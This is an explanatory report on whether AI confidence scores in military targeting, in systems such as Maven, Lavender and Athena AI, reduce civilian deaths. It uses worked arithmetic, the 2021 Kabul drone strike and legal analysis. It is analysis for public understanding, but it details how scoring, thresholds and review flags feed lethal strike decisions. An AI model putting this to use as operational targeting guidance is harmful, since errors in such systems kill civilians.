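# Whether probabilistic target classification reduces civilian harm in armed conflict

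## How a probability score enters a decision to strike

Probabilistic target classification uses software to estimate how likely a person, object or site is to be a military target. Soldiers with binoculars have long classified targets by sorting what they see into categories such as "military target" and "civilian". Over the past decade, machine-learning programs, which learn patterns from labelled examples, have taken over some of this sorting. They give each classification a confidence score, a number meant to show how likely the classification is to be right.

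The best-known platform of this kind is the US military's Maven Smart System, which grew out of a Pentagon project founded in 2017 and runs on software from the data company Palantir. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), every US combatant command already uses it. Matt Mande and Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, write in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

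Maven is a decision-support system, which gathers data and recommends or ranks targets while a person approves the strike. An autonomous weapon attacks without human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, point out that an autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a fighter will attack unless something prevents it, whereas the same error by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. A decision-support system's score therefore affects civilians through the people who use it and the procedures they work under.

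### One candidate, from data to strike

Armed forces describe targeting as a cycle, which NATO's *AJP-3.9* (November 2021) divides into six phases. A commander sets objectives, staff develop and validate targets, and planners work out which weapons or other means would produce the desired effect. The commander then approves a ranked list, units plan and carry out the strikes, and analysts assess the results. Staff use a classification score mostly in the second phase, while they are deciding what counts as a target. When a target turns up unexpectedly, the same steps have to happen much faster, usually within the current day's operations.

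*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive account by the AI Now Institute and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, illustrates the sequence with a fictional man named Christo, who lives in a town that an enemy army is watching. The army's algorithms have scanned satellite images for anomalies and picked out twelve sites in a month. At one of them, a disused community centre, unmarked trucks come and go, so the army tracks every phone that enters, including Christo's. Software intercepts and translates a text sent from his phone, and the translation contains the words "launching soon". The analyst on shift does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable.

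Telecoms records tie the SIM card to a 30-year-old man. The army also runs a program that uses call records, social media connections and facial recognition cameras to rate residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the opposing force. Christo's rating is seven. The army treats any case at or above a threshold of seven as a possible target, so the system classifies him as a member.

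An analyst then has three minutes to confirm or reject the rating, because the threat counts as imminent. The evidence includes two Facebook posts that software flagged as possible support for the opposing army, six recent calls to its members, three trips near one of its bases, and online contacts of whom 20 to 30 per cent belong to the army. All of this would also fit a man whose brother is a soldier. The analyst looks at only some of it before confirming the rating. Airwars gives the short time limit as one reason to expect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence shows it is wrong.

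Command signs off and sends a surveillance drone. Its software labels the objects going into the trucks as large boxes or crates. Based on size and gait, it labels the four people loading them as military-aged males. The analyst urges a strike before the convoy leaves. The case for the strike now rests on a machine translation, a SIM registration, a risk score and the drone's labels. Each could be wrong, and the seven out of ten covers the chance of error in only one of them.

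NATO doctrine requires several more checks before a candidate like this can be attacked. Staff must reach positive identification, which NATO defines as "reasonable certainty" about the target's function and location and that it is a valid military objective. The definition gives no percentage. The target is then validated against the commander's objectives, the law, the rules of engagement and the credibility of the sources. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected people and places, and separately estimate the unintended casualties and destruction that an attack would cause. Only a commander with target engagement authority can approve the attack.

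After an attack, the attacking force assesses whether the strike had the intended effect, whether to strike again, and what else was damaged. NATO's assessment process includes a mechanism for tracking civilian casualties. Without a record of who died, nobody can check the scores against what happened. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, 90 per cent of the cases scored 90 per cent are correct.

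### Objects, people and sites

Christo's story conflates several kinds of classification that fail in different ways, so a reader can infer little about the accuracy of one kind from the accuracy of another.

Objects in imagery are the simplest targets to classify. In Maven, computer-vision models scan live satellite or drone video and draw a yellow box around any patch of pixels that resembles the tanks or launchers in their training images. Human analysts then check the label, since a person can often judge the resemblance from the same picture. On a single screen, a user can pick a detected target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the effects.

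Scoring people is harder, since a fighter out of uniform looks like anyone else. The most discussed example is Lavender, a program that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. The magazine *+972* reported in 2024 that Lavender rated almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad militant. The features it used reportedly included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Others dispute the factual basis of the *+972* report, and *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) uses it as an illustration without vouching for it.

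These are proxies for membership, and none of them makes anyone a lawful target. They are useful only to the extent that they correlate with membership, and because each is weak, a system has to combine many of them. Wolf gives a hypothetical case with ten proxies. A person who shows all ten has a 90 per cent probability of being a real target. With nine, the probability might be 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which one is missing, and a single contrary feature, such as being female, might reduce it to 0.1 per cent. An analyst cannot check whether the combined probability is right by looking at a photograph.

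Operators also have to find the person who was scored. A program reportedly used alongside Lavender, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted them when a listed person reached home. This step adds a second chance of error, because someone else may be carrying the person's phone even when the classification is correct.

Sites in a database usually have a status but no number. On NATO's lists, an entity may be a candidate still in development, a validated target, a target with restrictions, or protected. A record that is out of date, missing or matched to the wrong building is a greater danger here than a bad guess. When US forces struck a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, operators had failed to load a no-strike list into the aircraft's guidance system. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel's study for the International Committee of the Red Cross,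 notes that this failure contributed to their mistaking the hospital for a Taliban compound. Wolf cites the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which was hit during the Kosovo war because the attackers mistook it for a different building. A confidence score on the original classification would not have caught either mistake.

### A label, a score or a referral

Software can report the same finding in different forms. In its observations on Holland Michel's study, the ICRC contrasts a system that labels a vehicle an armoured fighting vehicle with one that reports 85 per cent confidence that it is an enemy tank and recommends artillery. The label alone doesn't show whether the vehicle barely qualified for it or qualified easily.

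A graded score keeps that information but is easy to overinterpret. Holland Michel describes a confidence score as a measure of how closely something matches patterns the system has encountered before, and calls it "an imperfect metric" of whether the prediction is true in a given case. Not every rating is a probability, either. Christo's seven out of ten can't be taken to mean that seven in ten people like him are soldiers unless somebody has checked that they are.

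A graded score turns back into a plain label when a threshold is applied. Choosing the threshold means weighing the risk of missing fighters against the risk of selecting civilians, which Wolf illustrates with another invented case. Suppose that 99 per cent of people who match the full profile are real targets, but only half of all real targets match it. A force that requires a full match will rarely select a civilian but will miss half the fighters. If it accepts a nine-tenths match, it will find more fighters but also select more civilians.

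In a third design, the system classifies only the clear cases and flags doubtful ones for extra human review before any strike. Such a system ought to flag Christo, whose score is exactly on the threshold. In the Airwars story, the system instead classifies him as a member, and the analyst has to notice that he only just qualified.

Flags catch mistakes only when the system is uncertain about the cases it gets wrong. If the software scores a civilian at 95 out of 100 as a likely target, it will not flag the case.

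### Two routes to a civilian death

Strikes harm civilians in two ways. Misidentification is attacking a civilian or civilian object in the belief that it is a military target. Incidental harm is civilian death, injury or damage from an attack on a real military target. For example, the attack might kill a family in the next flat or a driver passing a depot.

A classification score estimates whether the target is what the attacker thinks it is, so it bears directly only on misidentification. It carries no information about who else is in the building. Even if Lavender identified a man correctly and "Where's Daddy?", the program reportedly used to track him, had the correct address, striking him at home may still kill his children. Wolf observes that this choice of location would appear to maximise the collateral damage, and treats it as a matter for a different legal duty from the duty to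 verify targets. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military and, separately, to take feasible precautions to limit harm to everyone else. Its presumption of civilian status also requires a force to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

Blanchard and Bruun mention suggestions that software could also help with incidental harm by improving collateral damage estimates, for instance through mapping critical infrastructure. Those estimates come from a different tool than the classification score, so improving them would not be evidence that the score works.

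### The arithmetic of misidentification

A short formula ties the steps together:

Civilians struck by misidentification = N × p × (1 − f × c)

Here N is the number of candidate targets, and p is the share of them who are civilians. Of those civilians, f is the share who get flagged, and c is the share of flagged civilians whom reviewers catch. Wolf uses a similar measure, the "detection rate", which is the rate at which human operators spot civilians whom a system has wrongly proposed.

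Suppose a force has 1,000 candidates (N = 1,000), of whom 10 per cent are civilians (p = 0.10). With no flags, it strikes all 100 civilians. Now suppose the system flags 60 per cent of the civilians (f = 0.6) and reviewers catch 70 per cent of those flagged (c = 0.7). The system flags 60 civilians, and reviewers save 42 of them. The force strikes the other 58, of whom 18 were reviewed and approved as targets and 40 were never flagged.

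Because f and c multiply, neither can make up for the other. Perfect reviewers would not save the 40 unflagged civilians, and perfect flagging would save nobody if reviewers approved every strike. In the reported account of Lavender, an operator checked every candidate, so f equals 1 and the result depends only on c. But the operator checked only whether the target was male, which could catch a woman listed by mistake but not a man.

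The value of p concerns only those on the candidate list. It is easy to confuse with the base rate, which is the share of real military targets among everything the system scores. A program that rates a whole population scores mostly civilians, so its base rate is low. The base rate, the quality of the scores and the threshold together determine p. Lowering the threshold will usually raise both N and p.

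The formula also assumes that the force strikes every candidate reviewers do not reject, which real forces do not always do. A former official said that the Gospel, another Israeli system, produced 100 targets a day and that the military attacked half of them. When the candidates are sites, the formula counts misidentified buildings, each of which can hold many people. It leaves out incidental harm, including bystanders killed alongside a misidentified person.

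People in the debate mostly disagree about the real size of each term, not about the multiplication, and armed forces publish very little that would settle it. The best public figures are for N, and they come from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven. She says the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media (2026). If N only doubled in the worked example, the force would strike 116 civilians with flags in place, more than the 100 it struck without them. Manson also thinks that the ability to cross-check is eroding as the pace rises, which would mean a lower c. Mande and Allen disagree, writing in their CSIS analysis that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement.

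There are three broad positions on whether probability scores protect civilians. Supporters say they do, because software can take in more of the available information than an analyst can and can direct human attention to the doubtful cases. Critics say scores hide doubt, because a number makes a guess look like a measurement, and hurried reviewers then approve it while responsibility spreads across everyone who handled the case. Others say civilian harm depends more on strike policy than on scores, because policy sets how many targets commanders want, how much doubt they tolerate and how many bystander deaths they accept.

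## The case that scores and flags protect civilians

Supporters of these tools usually start from the mistakes people make without them. Much of the evidence comes from CNA, a research organisation that works for the US government. Larry Lewis and others there have studied about 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians, in countries including Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen.

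*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) uses this work to explain why earlier efforts at protection failed. Between 2006 and 2008, US and allied forces in Afghanistan tried to reduce civilian casualties, but the number of incidents kept rising. In about half of the incidents, the target itself was civilian, whereas commanders had assumed that the victims were near a real military target. More accurate weapons don't prevent harm when the target has been misidentified.

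After CNA analysed the incidents in 2009, the coalition changed its guidance on air strikes and checkpoints, and civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within a year. The changes involved no AI, and CNA was judging the results of its own advice. Still, the episode suggests that forces can prevent some of these deaths once they know what leads to them.

The share of harm that comes from misidentification is uncertain. The figure of one half covers only Afghanistan, and Lewis and Ilachinski give no separate count of the Afghan incidents behind it. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) reviews 216 cases from the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria that the military had accepted as credible. Misidentification appeared in only 4 per cent of the Pentagon's records. At the sites that the New York Times visited, however, it was a major factor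 in 17 per cent of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. Lewis and a colleague had warned in 2018 that a military with few troops on the ground would systematically undercount its misidentifications.

Even a perfect classification score could prevent only that part of the harm. But most of the bystander deaths that Lewis and Ilachinski reviewed were also unintended, because the attackers didn't know civilians were there. At the sites the Times visited, failure to detect civilians was a factor in 37 per cent of the credible cases and nearly three-quarters of all casualties. Often the civilians were visible in the surveillance video, but either nobody noticed them or nobody mentioned them before the strike. Software that detects people in video could plausibly help here.

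### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

Lewis and Ilachinski apply their ideas to a US drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul during the evacuation of Afghanistan. Three days earlier, an attack at the airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. Intelligence reports warned that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, was about to attack again, and several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. The timeline below comes from CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021), the transcript of a press briefing by the general responsible for the strike.

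At 8:52 a.m., a white Corolla stopped at a compound that analysts linked to ISIS-K, and a man there handed over a bag. Drones followed the car for the next eight hours. At 9:35 it reached another compound, where US officials later learned the aid group Nutrition and Education International had an office. Shortly before 11:22, the men unloaded bags and jugs. At about the same time, a report came in that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies.

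The car returned to the aid group's compound at two o'clock, and men loaded the boot with items that the strike cell, the team running the operation, took for explosives. Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike* reports that analysts judged one package to be explosives from "the careful handling and size of the material". Central Command later began an investigation but never finished it. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) reports that 66 redacted pages of the investigation came out after a lawsuit.

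At 4:51 p.m. the driver, an aid worker named Ahmadi, backed into a courtyard three kilometres from the airport. A man walked up to the car, and the strike cell took him for a co-conspirator. Two minutes later a Hellfire missile hit the car, killing three men and seven children. The Department of the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) concluded that neither the car nor its driver had posed any risk to US forces. It attributed the strike to errors in execution, breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes.

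A warning could have come as early as 9:35, more than seven hours before the strike. Lewis and Ilachinski point out that US analysts count a car's visits to suspected enemy sites as evidence against it, but have no similar process for counting visits that suggest it is harmless. A map of civilian sites would have marked the aid office. Part of the US government already knew of the group, which was registered with the US Agency for International Development. For the warning to work, someone would have had to enter the office's address in a database that the strike cell used.

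An accurate program would also have reported the car's cargo as a large package with unknown contents, because no camera could see inside it. The strike cell instead had a yes-or-no judgement that the package was explosives, which made everything the car did afterwards look more dangerous.

The clearest opportunity came two minutes before launch, when a child was visible on the video. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who led the inspector general's investigation, told reporters that the team "100% did not pick up on the child", CBS News reported. A program scanning the courtyard for people might have spotted the child, although McKenzie described the figures reviewers later found as partly obscured and only briefly visible. An alert would not have corrected the mistake about the car, and commanders who believed a bomb was minutes away from a crowded airport might have fired anyway. For that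 reason, Lewis and Ilachinski suggest pairing the alert with an automatic pause to give people time to look again.

Scoring the car itself might have made matters worse. Janes reported that Said thought the intelligence was sound but had been wrongly connected to "a specific house" and "that car". Software given the same facts (a white Corolla, a stop at a suspect compound, heavy packages) could easily have given the car a high score, and then no flag would have appeared. The warnings most likely to work that day would have drawn on evidence the strike cell wasn't looking for.

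They would also have had to reach the right person, and the support team operating the drones could pass extra context to the strike cell only through a secure chat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Said recommended better information sharing and a "red team" to challenge the prevailing interpretation. A flag could automate a small part of the red team's work.

### Software that looks for civilians

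CNA's proposals are based on the ways people miss civilians. Drone operators often zoom in on the target just before firing, so they lose sight of anyone approaching. Forces in Afghanistan dealt with this by switching to a wider view before deciding to fire. Lewis and Ilachinski propose using object-recognition software, similar to Maven's, to monitor the surrounding area and alert the operator when somebody enters it. The alert has to come early, because in more than half of the credible cases in Khan's records, one or two civilians walked or drove into the target area after the weapon had left the aircraft.

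A second proposal addresses outdated harm estimates. Staff may estimate likely casualties from images taken days or weeks before an attack, and no standard tool checks whether anything has changed since. Software could compare the old images with new ones and point out differences, such as extra cars beside a building that was supposed to be empty. CNA also proposes an alert for when a drone loses the car it was tracking and follows a different one, and another for symbols such as the red cross, which are hard to see through an infrared camera.

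None of these functions involves deciding whether someone is a militant, so success with them would be poor evidence for a program like Lavender.

In 2023 CNA reported that every incident it had studied involved at least one of 12 pathways to harm, and that AI could reduce all 12 at least partly. The researchers reached this judgement by matching types of AI to types of mistake. They did not run the software on old footage to see how many deaths it would have prevented. The only trials Lewis and Ilachinski mention are Australian field experiments in recognising protected symbols, which they say showed the function was useful. In 2022 they saw no military trying to acquire tools mainly to protect civilians, and the flags in Maven date only from 2026.

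An Australian company has built Athena AI, a system close to what CNA had in mind. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how it searches for non-combatants, protected symbols, and signs of surrender or injury, and alerts the operator when it finds them. The screen also shows the software's confidence and the probability of blast damage. Lawyers, ethicists and engineers wrote a 70-page framework for the system, and the team reviews it every six months.

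Athena AI is used to find reasons to hold fire, which changes the consequences of its mistakes. If it wrongly marks a fighter as protected, the force may lose a target. If it misses a civilian, the operator is no worse off than without it, as long as nobody treats the absence of an alert as permission to shoot. Roberson and colleagues want operators to learn when to trust the system, when to cross-check it and how to read its confidence ratings. Several of them helped to develop the system, and Bornstein works for the company. Testing was still under way when they wrote, and they give no results on casualties.

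Palantir, which makes Maven's software, instead checks proposed targets against lists of places. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a demonstration of the software by Palantir engineers at an exhibition in Washington in 2025. The Collateral Concern Check searches a circle around the target for schools, hospitals, housing and other civilian sites, and always uses the US military's global No Strike List. Commanders choose the radius, any additional data and how many times the check must run. Another Palantir program, Target Workbench, can use AI to search reports, photographs and video for signs of civilians, and users confirm or reject what it finds.

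This kind of check depends on the accuracy of its lists. Palantir's engineers acknowledge that the No Strike List can be out of date, and they suggest supplementing it with phone locations, social media and material from aid groups. But Khan found that officers had deliberately removed some sites from the list. In Mosul in 2017, the military removed a hospital after deciding that only Islamic State was using it, even though analysts had seen images of children there. The strike on the hospital killed four civilians and injured six. A search of the amended list would not have flagged the hospital. The US Air Force uses Target Workbench, but the claims that these tools protect civilians come from Palantir, which offered no casualty figures to support them.

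The clearest example of a program handing a doubtful case to a human is in a German design study, *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart and colleagues, 2025). It describes a hypothetical submarine whose software classifies the ships around it. Two are clearly civilian. The third is a whaling ship, a type the software appears not to have been trained to recognise. The software gives its highest score, 28 per cent, to "training ship", which counts as civilian, and 20 per cent to "patrol boat", a military class.

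Both guesses are wrong, but the scores are so low and close together that the software does not pick either one. It puts a red box around the ship and warns the officer that a mistake could lead to damage to the submarine or an attack on civilians. A heat map shows which parts of the picture influenced each guess. The officer zooms in on the part that looked military, sees a harpoon, and orders the submarine to dive out of the whaler's way. If the software had picked the guess with the higher score, a small change in the scores could have led it to label the whaler a warship.

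The officer and the submarine are fictional, but the classification scores come from a real image that the researchers chose to illustrate the point. This single image shows that the design is technically feasible, but not how often an unfamiliar ship would be mislabeled with high confidence and pass without a warning. The researchers work for HENSOLDT, which makes military sensors, and for the Fraunhofer research institute.

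### Why a graded score should help

The general argument for all these designs is that human judgement also errs, so the software should be compared with the people who now do the work. It can reduce harm without being better than analysts at everything, by catching things they miss, as a people-detector in Kabul might have done. This requires the software's mistakes to differ from the analysts' mistakes. A program trained on analysts' past decisions might share their blind spots and so confirm their errors.

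A yes-or-no label leaves out how uncertain the classification is. Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, describes a habit called the "best guess" strategy. Because people find it hard to reason with uncertain evidence, analysts tend to accept or reject it completely, and end up too confident. Describing the uncertainty in words doesn't solve the problem, since under US intelligence standards "likely" can mean as little as 55 per cent. Voss also cites the ICRC's commentary on the law of armed conflict, which says that attackers must seek more information even if there is "only slight doubt". A commander could see that doubt in a score of 85 per cent, if cases with that score really are wrong more often than cases scored 99.

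Scores can also help analysts choose which cases to review when time is short. Suppose the force with 1,000 candidates, 100 of them civilians, has time to examine only 200 properly. If the software labels everyone "target", the analysts have to pick cases at random, and on average they will see 20 of the civilians. If it instead gives well-calibrated scores, with 800 candidates at a 97 per cent probability of being targets and 200 at 62 per cent, the high-scoring group will contain about 24 civilians and the low-scoring group about 76. If the analysts examine the low scorers and catch 70 per cent of the civilians they see, the force will strike about 47 civilians, compared with 86 if they check at random and catch the same share.

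The force could instead spend the same time reviewing everybody. The 200 reviews take 50 hours at 15 minutes each, which would allow three minutes for each of the 1,000 candidates. To match the targeted review, analysts would have to catch 53 of the 100 civilians in those three-minute checks.

This is the strongest practical argument for flags, and it rests on three conditions. Mistakes have to cluster among the low scores, or reviewing the lowest 200 would be no better than reviewing 200 at random. Reviewers must be able to recognise a mistake when the software sends them one, which experiments can test. And the force must use the time it saves to review doubtful cases rather than to find more targets.

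Some supporters of the technology want more strikes as well as safer ones. The retired general David Deptula, who led air operations early in the Afghan war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that approving a target in Syria in 2015 could take more than 45 days, partly because some strikes required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed. The magazine suggests that better assurance about civilians could shorten such delays. Lewis told Khan that forces use precision weapons and other advanced capabilities to make attacks they couldn't have made before, and that "we don't use them to buy down risk for civilians". A flag that makes each strike safer could still leave total deaths unchanged if it also makes commanders willing to strike more often.

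The last step in the argument is that recorded scores can be audited. In the submarine design, the software logs each warning and click, so an investigator can tell whether the officer saw the warning before acting. Athena AI's developers can trace each version of the model back to its training data and test results. With enough records, a force could discover that classifications scored at 90 per cent were right only 70 per cent of the time, and correct the scores.

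Audits of this sort have worked before, without AI. CNA checked casualty rates in Afghanistan every month. In January 2011 it noticed that the rates were rising for several types of operation and alerted headquarters. Headquarters changed its procedures, and the rates fell. The records also showed that civilian harm rose overall after forces stopped firing warning shots. Forces had stopped because a few shots had hurt civilians, but soldiers then had fewer ways to warn approaching drivers.

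Those audits depended on someone counting the casualties and on commanders acting on the count. Lewis and Ilachinski note that the military does not use the results of real strikes to correct the models behind its harm estimates. Officials interviewed survivors or witnesses for only two of the 1,311 Pentagon assessments on Iraq and Syria that the Times obtained.

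## The case that scores hide doubt and weaken judgement

Critics of target scoring argue that a score changes what a commander thinks about, though they rarely defend the way analysts worked before scoring. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (Dorsey, 2025) makes this argument mainly about the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. No formula sets how much harm is excessive. In its commentary on the treaty that contains the rule, the ICRC allows commanders a fairly broad margin of judgement and asks for "common sense and good faith".

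Dorsey thinks software encourages a "quantification fallacy", the belief that measurable inputs can capture the moral and legal difficulties of war. A commander who receives a number early tends to reason from it, and unmeasured factors go undiscussed.

### Counting in war since Vietnam

Dorsey traces this habit to the Vietnam War, when the US military's Hamlet Evaluation System rated villages on factors such as enemy presence and government control. Subjective answers and manipulated data undermined the ratings. Critics later named the underlying mistake after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary. Officials who make it attend to what they can measure and treat everything else as irrelevant.

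In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, the economists Dell and Querubin used the rounding of these ratings to study the bombing. They explain in a shorter article that an algorithm combined data from 169 questions into a score from 1 (very insecure) to 5 (very secure), then rounded it to a whole number. The mainframe did not save or print the unrounded scores, so Air Force planners never saw them. The planners saw a 1 for a hamlet that scored 1.49 and a 2 for a nearly identical hamlet that scored 1.51.

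Because the ratings influenced where bombs fell, the two economists could compare hamlets with scores on either side of a rounding point. Bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity and weakened local government. The study measures the effects of bombing, so it doesn't show whether planners without scores would have chosen better. But it does show how rounding can hide doubt, since a planner who saw a 2 had no way of knowing that it was almost a 1.

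Dorsey traces the same habit in later doctrine. In the late twentieth century, "network-centric warfare" linked sensors, commanders and weapons so forces could act faster. After 2001, US drones carried out "signature strikes" on people whose behaviour fitted a pattern, often without confirming who they were. Software also estimated how many bystanders an attack would kill, though Dorsey notes that such models often leave out secondary explosions.

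The United States also set a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed approval from a superior. It was reportedly 30 in some operations and zero in others. The lawyer Geoffrey Corn, whom Dorsey cites, says the value existed to refer hard cases to senior commanders and did not define what the law allows. Dorsey replies that it still pulls later judgements towards it, so that deaths below the limit come to seem normal. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018.

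This history supports Dorsey's point that AI extends an old habit. It is weaker evidence that using numbers causes civilian deaths, because bad data and permissive policy could explain much of the harm. Numerical cut-offs can also restrict strikes, as when a cut-off of zero effectively banned any strike expected to kill civilians unless a senior officer approved it.

Critics often treat four claims as one, though they need different kinds of evidence. The first is that a single number merges several kinds of doubt. The second is that a precise figure looks more certain than the data behind it. The third is that a score measures resemblance to past targets, while the legal question is whether a force may attack this one. The fourth is that when people share a procedure, nobody feels accountable.

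### One number for several kinds of doubt

Suppose a program gives each of four men a score of 70, although the doubt about each has a different source. The first appears only in a blurred drone image. The second lives in a mountain district, but the program was trained on data from a city. The third man's phone is registered under someone else's name. The fourth keeps accounts for an armed group, and lawyers disagree about whether that makes him a fighter.

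The four cases have the same score but need different responses. A second drone pass might provide a better image, and a call to the telecoms company might correct the record. Someone who knows the mountain district could say whether the man's behaviour is unusual there. More surveillance will not settle the accountant's case.

In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) agree with many states that a force may attack any member of an organised armed group except medical and religious personnel. ICRC guidance limits this to members with a "continuous combat function" and treats the rest as civilians unless they are directly taking part in hostilities. A program trained on the broader definition could be 99 per cent confident that a group's accountant is a lawful target, and correct by that definition, while a lawyer who follows the ICRC would call the strike a misidentification.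 The two definitions would also produce different counts of civilians from the same list of candidates.

Other errors may produce no visible doubt. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, warns that a program trained on skewed data might treat all civilian men as combatants. If fighters misused one ambulance, it might treat every ambulance as a target. Viveros Álvarez, a lawyer who sits on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, presents these as possibilities, not recorded cases.

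A score may also cover only one link in a chain, as the risk rating did in the fictional case of Christo. If a similar case had four links, one of them a risk rating, and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that the whole case holds would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent, but a commander who saw only the risk rating would see 90 per cent.

One remedy is for software to report, with each score, how firm it is and what is causing the doubt. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, distinguish the probability that a judgement is true from the confidence analysts have in reaching it. Another hour of surveillance is much more likely to change a 70 per cent estimate based on one blurred image than the same estimate based on weeks of surveillance.

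That would help with some of the four men. Software can measure blur, and it can sometimes detect that a place differs from its training data. It cannot flag a wrong phone record when nothing else contradicts it, and it should not settle a legal dispute about who counts as a fighter. Researchers could test whether reasons help reviewers by giving them the same cases with and without reasons and counting how many civilians they correctly identify.

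### Precision and false certainty

Dorsey writes that algorithmic recommendations can give a false "veneer of objectivity". Intelligence agencies have long worried about percentages for a similar reason. A 2007 US National Intelligence Estimate avoided them because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". In 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood.

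Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this worry in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, using survey experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They reasoned that if numbers create an illusion of rigour, people who see percentages should be more willing to support a proposed action, or should at least react more strongly for or against it. These people should also be less interested in gathering more information.

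People who saw numerical estimates were actually less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering information. But when participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were least accurate.

This is the best direct evidence on the claim, and it contradicts the critics where people are reading someone else's estimate. It may not apply to targeting, because the participants were answering a survey and the study compared numbers with vague words in human assessments. An officer might trust a machine's 87 per cent more than a colleague's. The analyst in Christo's story had three minutes to decide, too little time to seek more information even if the analyst had wanted it. Armed forces could repeat the experiment with scored targets and a time limit.

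Unaided judgement is also an unreliable standard of comparison. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) found flaws in how 1,894 national security officials assessed uncertainty. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance, so part of the problem with numbers may be easy to fix.

Viveros Álvarez raises a different objection to precise figures, that even an honestly reported success rate can mislead. Some systems keep learning from new data, so last month's rate may not describe today's program. A low error rate can also still mean a large number of errors. A program that classifies 50,000 people with 98 per cent accuracy is wrong about 1,000 of them.

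The usual reply is to show a range, such as "60 to 95 per cent", instead of a single score of "85 per cent". A range protects civilians only if the force has a rule about which end to compare with the threshold. If the threshold is 80 per cent, a score of 85 passes, but a rule that uses the lower end of the range would send the same case to extra review. The presumption of civilian status is a good argument for such a rule. The range can still be wrong, because a program working from an outdated record may produce a narrow range around a false answer, and only a check against real outcomes would reveal the error.

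### Resemblance and lawful status

Leila, a hypothetical aid worker, arranges food convoys through territory held by an armed group. She calls the group's checkpoint commanders several times a week. She changes phones when networks fail, sleeps in a different town most nights and belongs to a WhatsApp group where militants announce road closures. A program trained on the phone records of known militants gives her a score of 92.

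The program may be working as its designers intended. Leila's records look like a fighter's, and perhaps 92 of every 100 people with such records belong to the group, but she is one of the other eight. Viveros Álvarez describes the same danger with even weaker links, such as having attended the same school as a fighter or sharing an acquaintance with one.

Under the tests Schmitt and Schauss set out, whether a force may lawfully attack Leila depends on what she is and what she is doing. A force may attack members of the enemy's armed forces or of an organised armed group, though it is disputed whether this includes members who don't fight. It may attack anyone else only while that person is directly taking part in hostilities. Leila's phone records provide little evidence on most of these points.

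| Legal question | What Leila's phone records show | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Is she a member of the armed group? | Frequent calls to its commanders | Her employer, and the purpose of the calls |
| If she is a member, does her role involve combat? (the ICRC's test) | Almost nothing | Evidence of what she does for the group |
| If she is not a member, is she taking a direct part in hostilities now? | Where her phone is | Watching what she is doing |
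| Is there too much doubt to attack? | How often similar people are members | A judgement on all the evidence |

Timing causes as much trouble as identity. Schmitt and Schauss give the example of someone digging beside a road, who may or may not be planting a bomb. Buildings raise the same problem. A house that once stored weapons is a lawful target only if the enemy still uses it for military purposes or will do so in future, and attacking it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A program may have correctly learned that such houses are often targets but have no information about what is in this one today.

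The amount of doubt the law tolerates isn't a fixed percentage either. Schmitt and Schauss argue that forces may sometimes attack despite some doubt, since states have always done so, but they name no threshold because it depends on the situation. They express their approach in formulae but warn that treating these as mechanical calculations would badly distort what they mean.

Defenders of scoring can fairly reply that people also reason from resemblance. An analyst who sees a man digging by a road thinks of earlier bombers, and the Kabul strike cell was looking for a white Corolla. But a new fact can overturn an analyst's first impression more easily than a program's score. An analyst who asks why Leila keeps calling a commander may find out about the convoys, which a program that reads only phone records cannot take into account.

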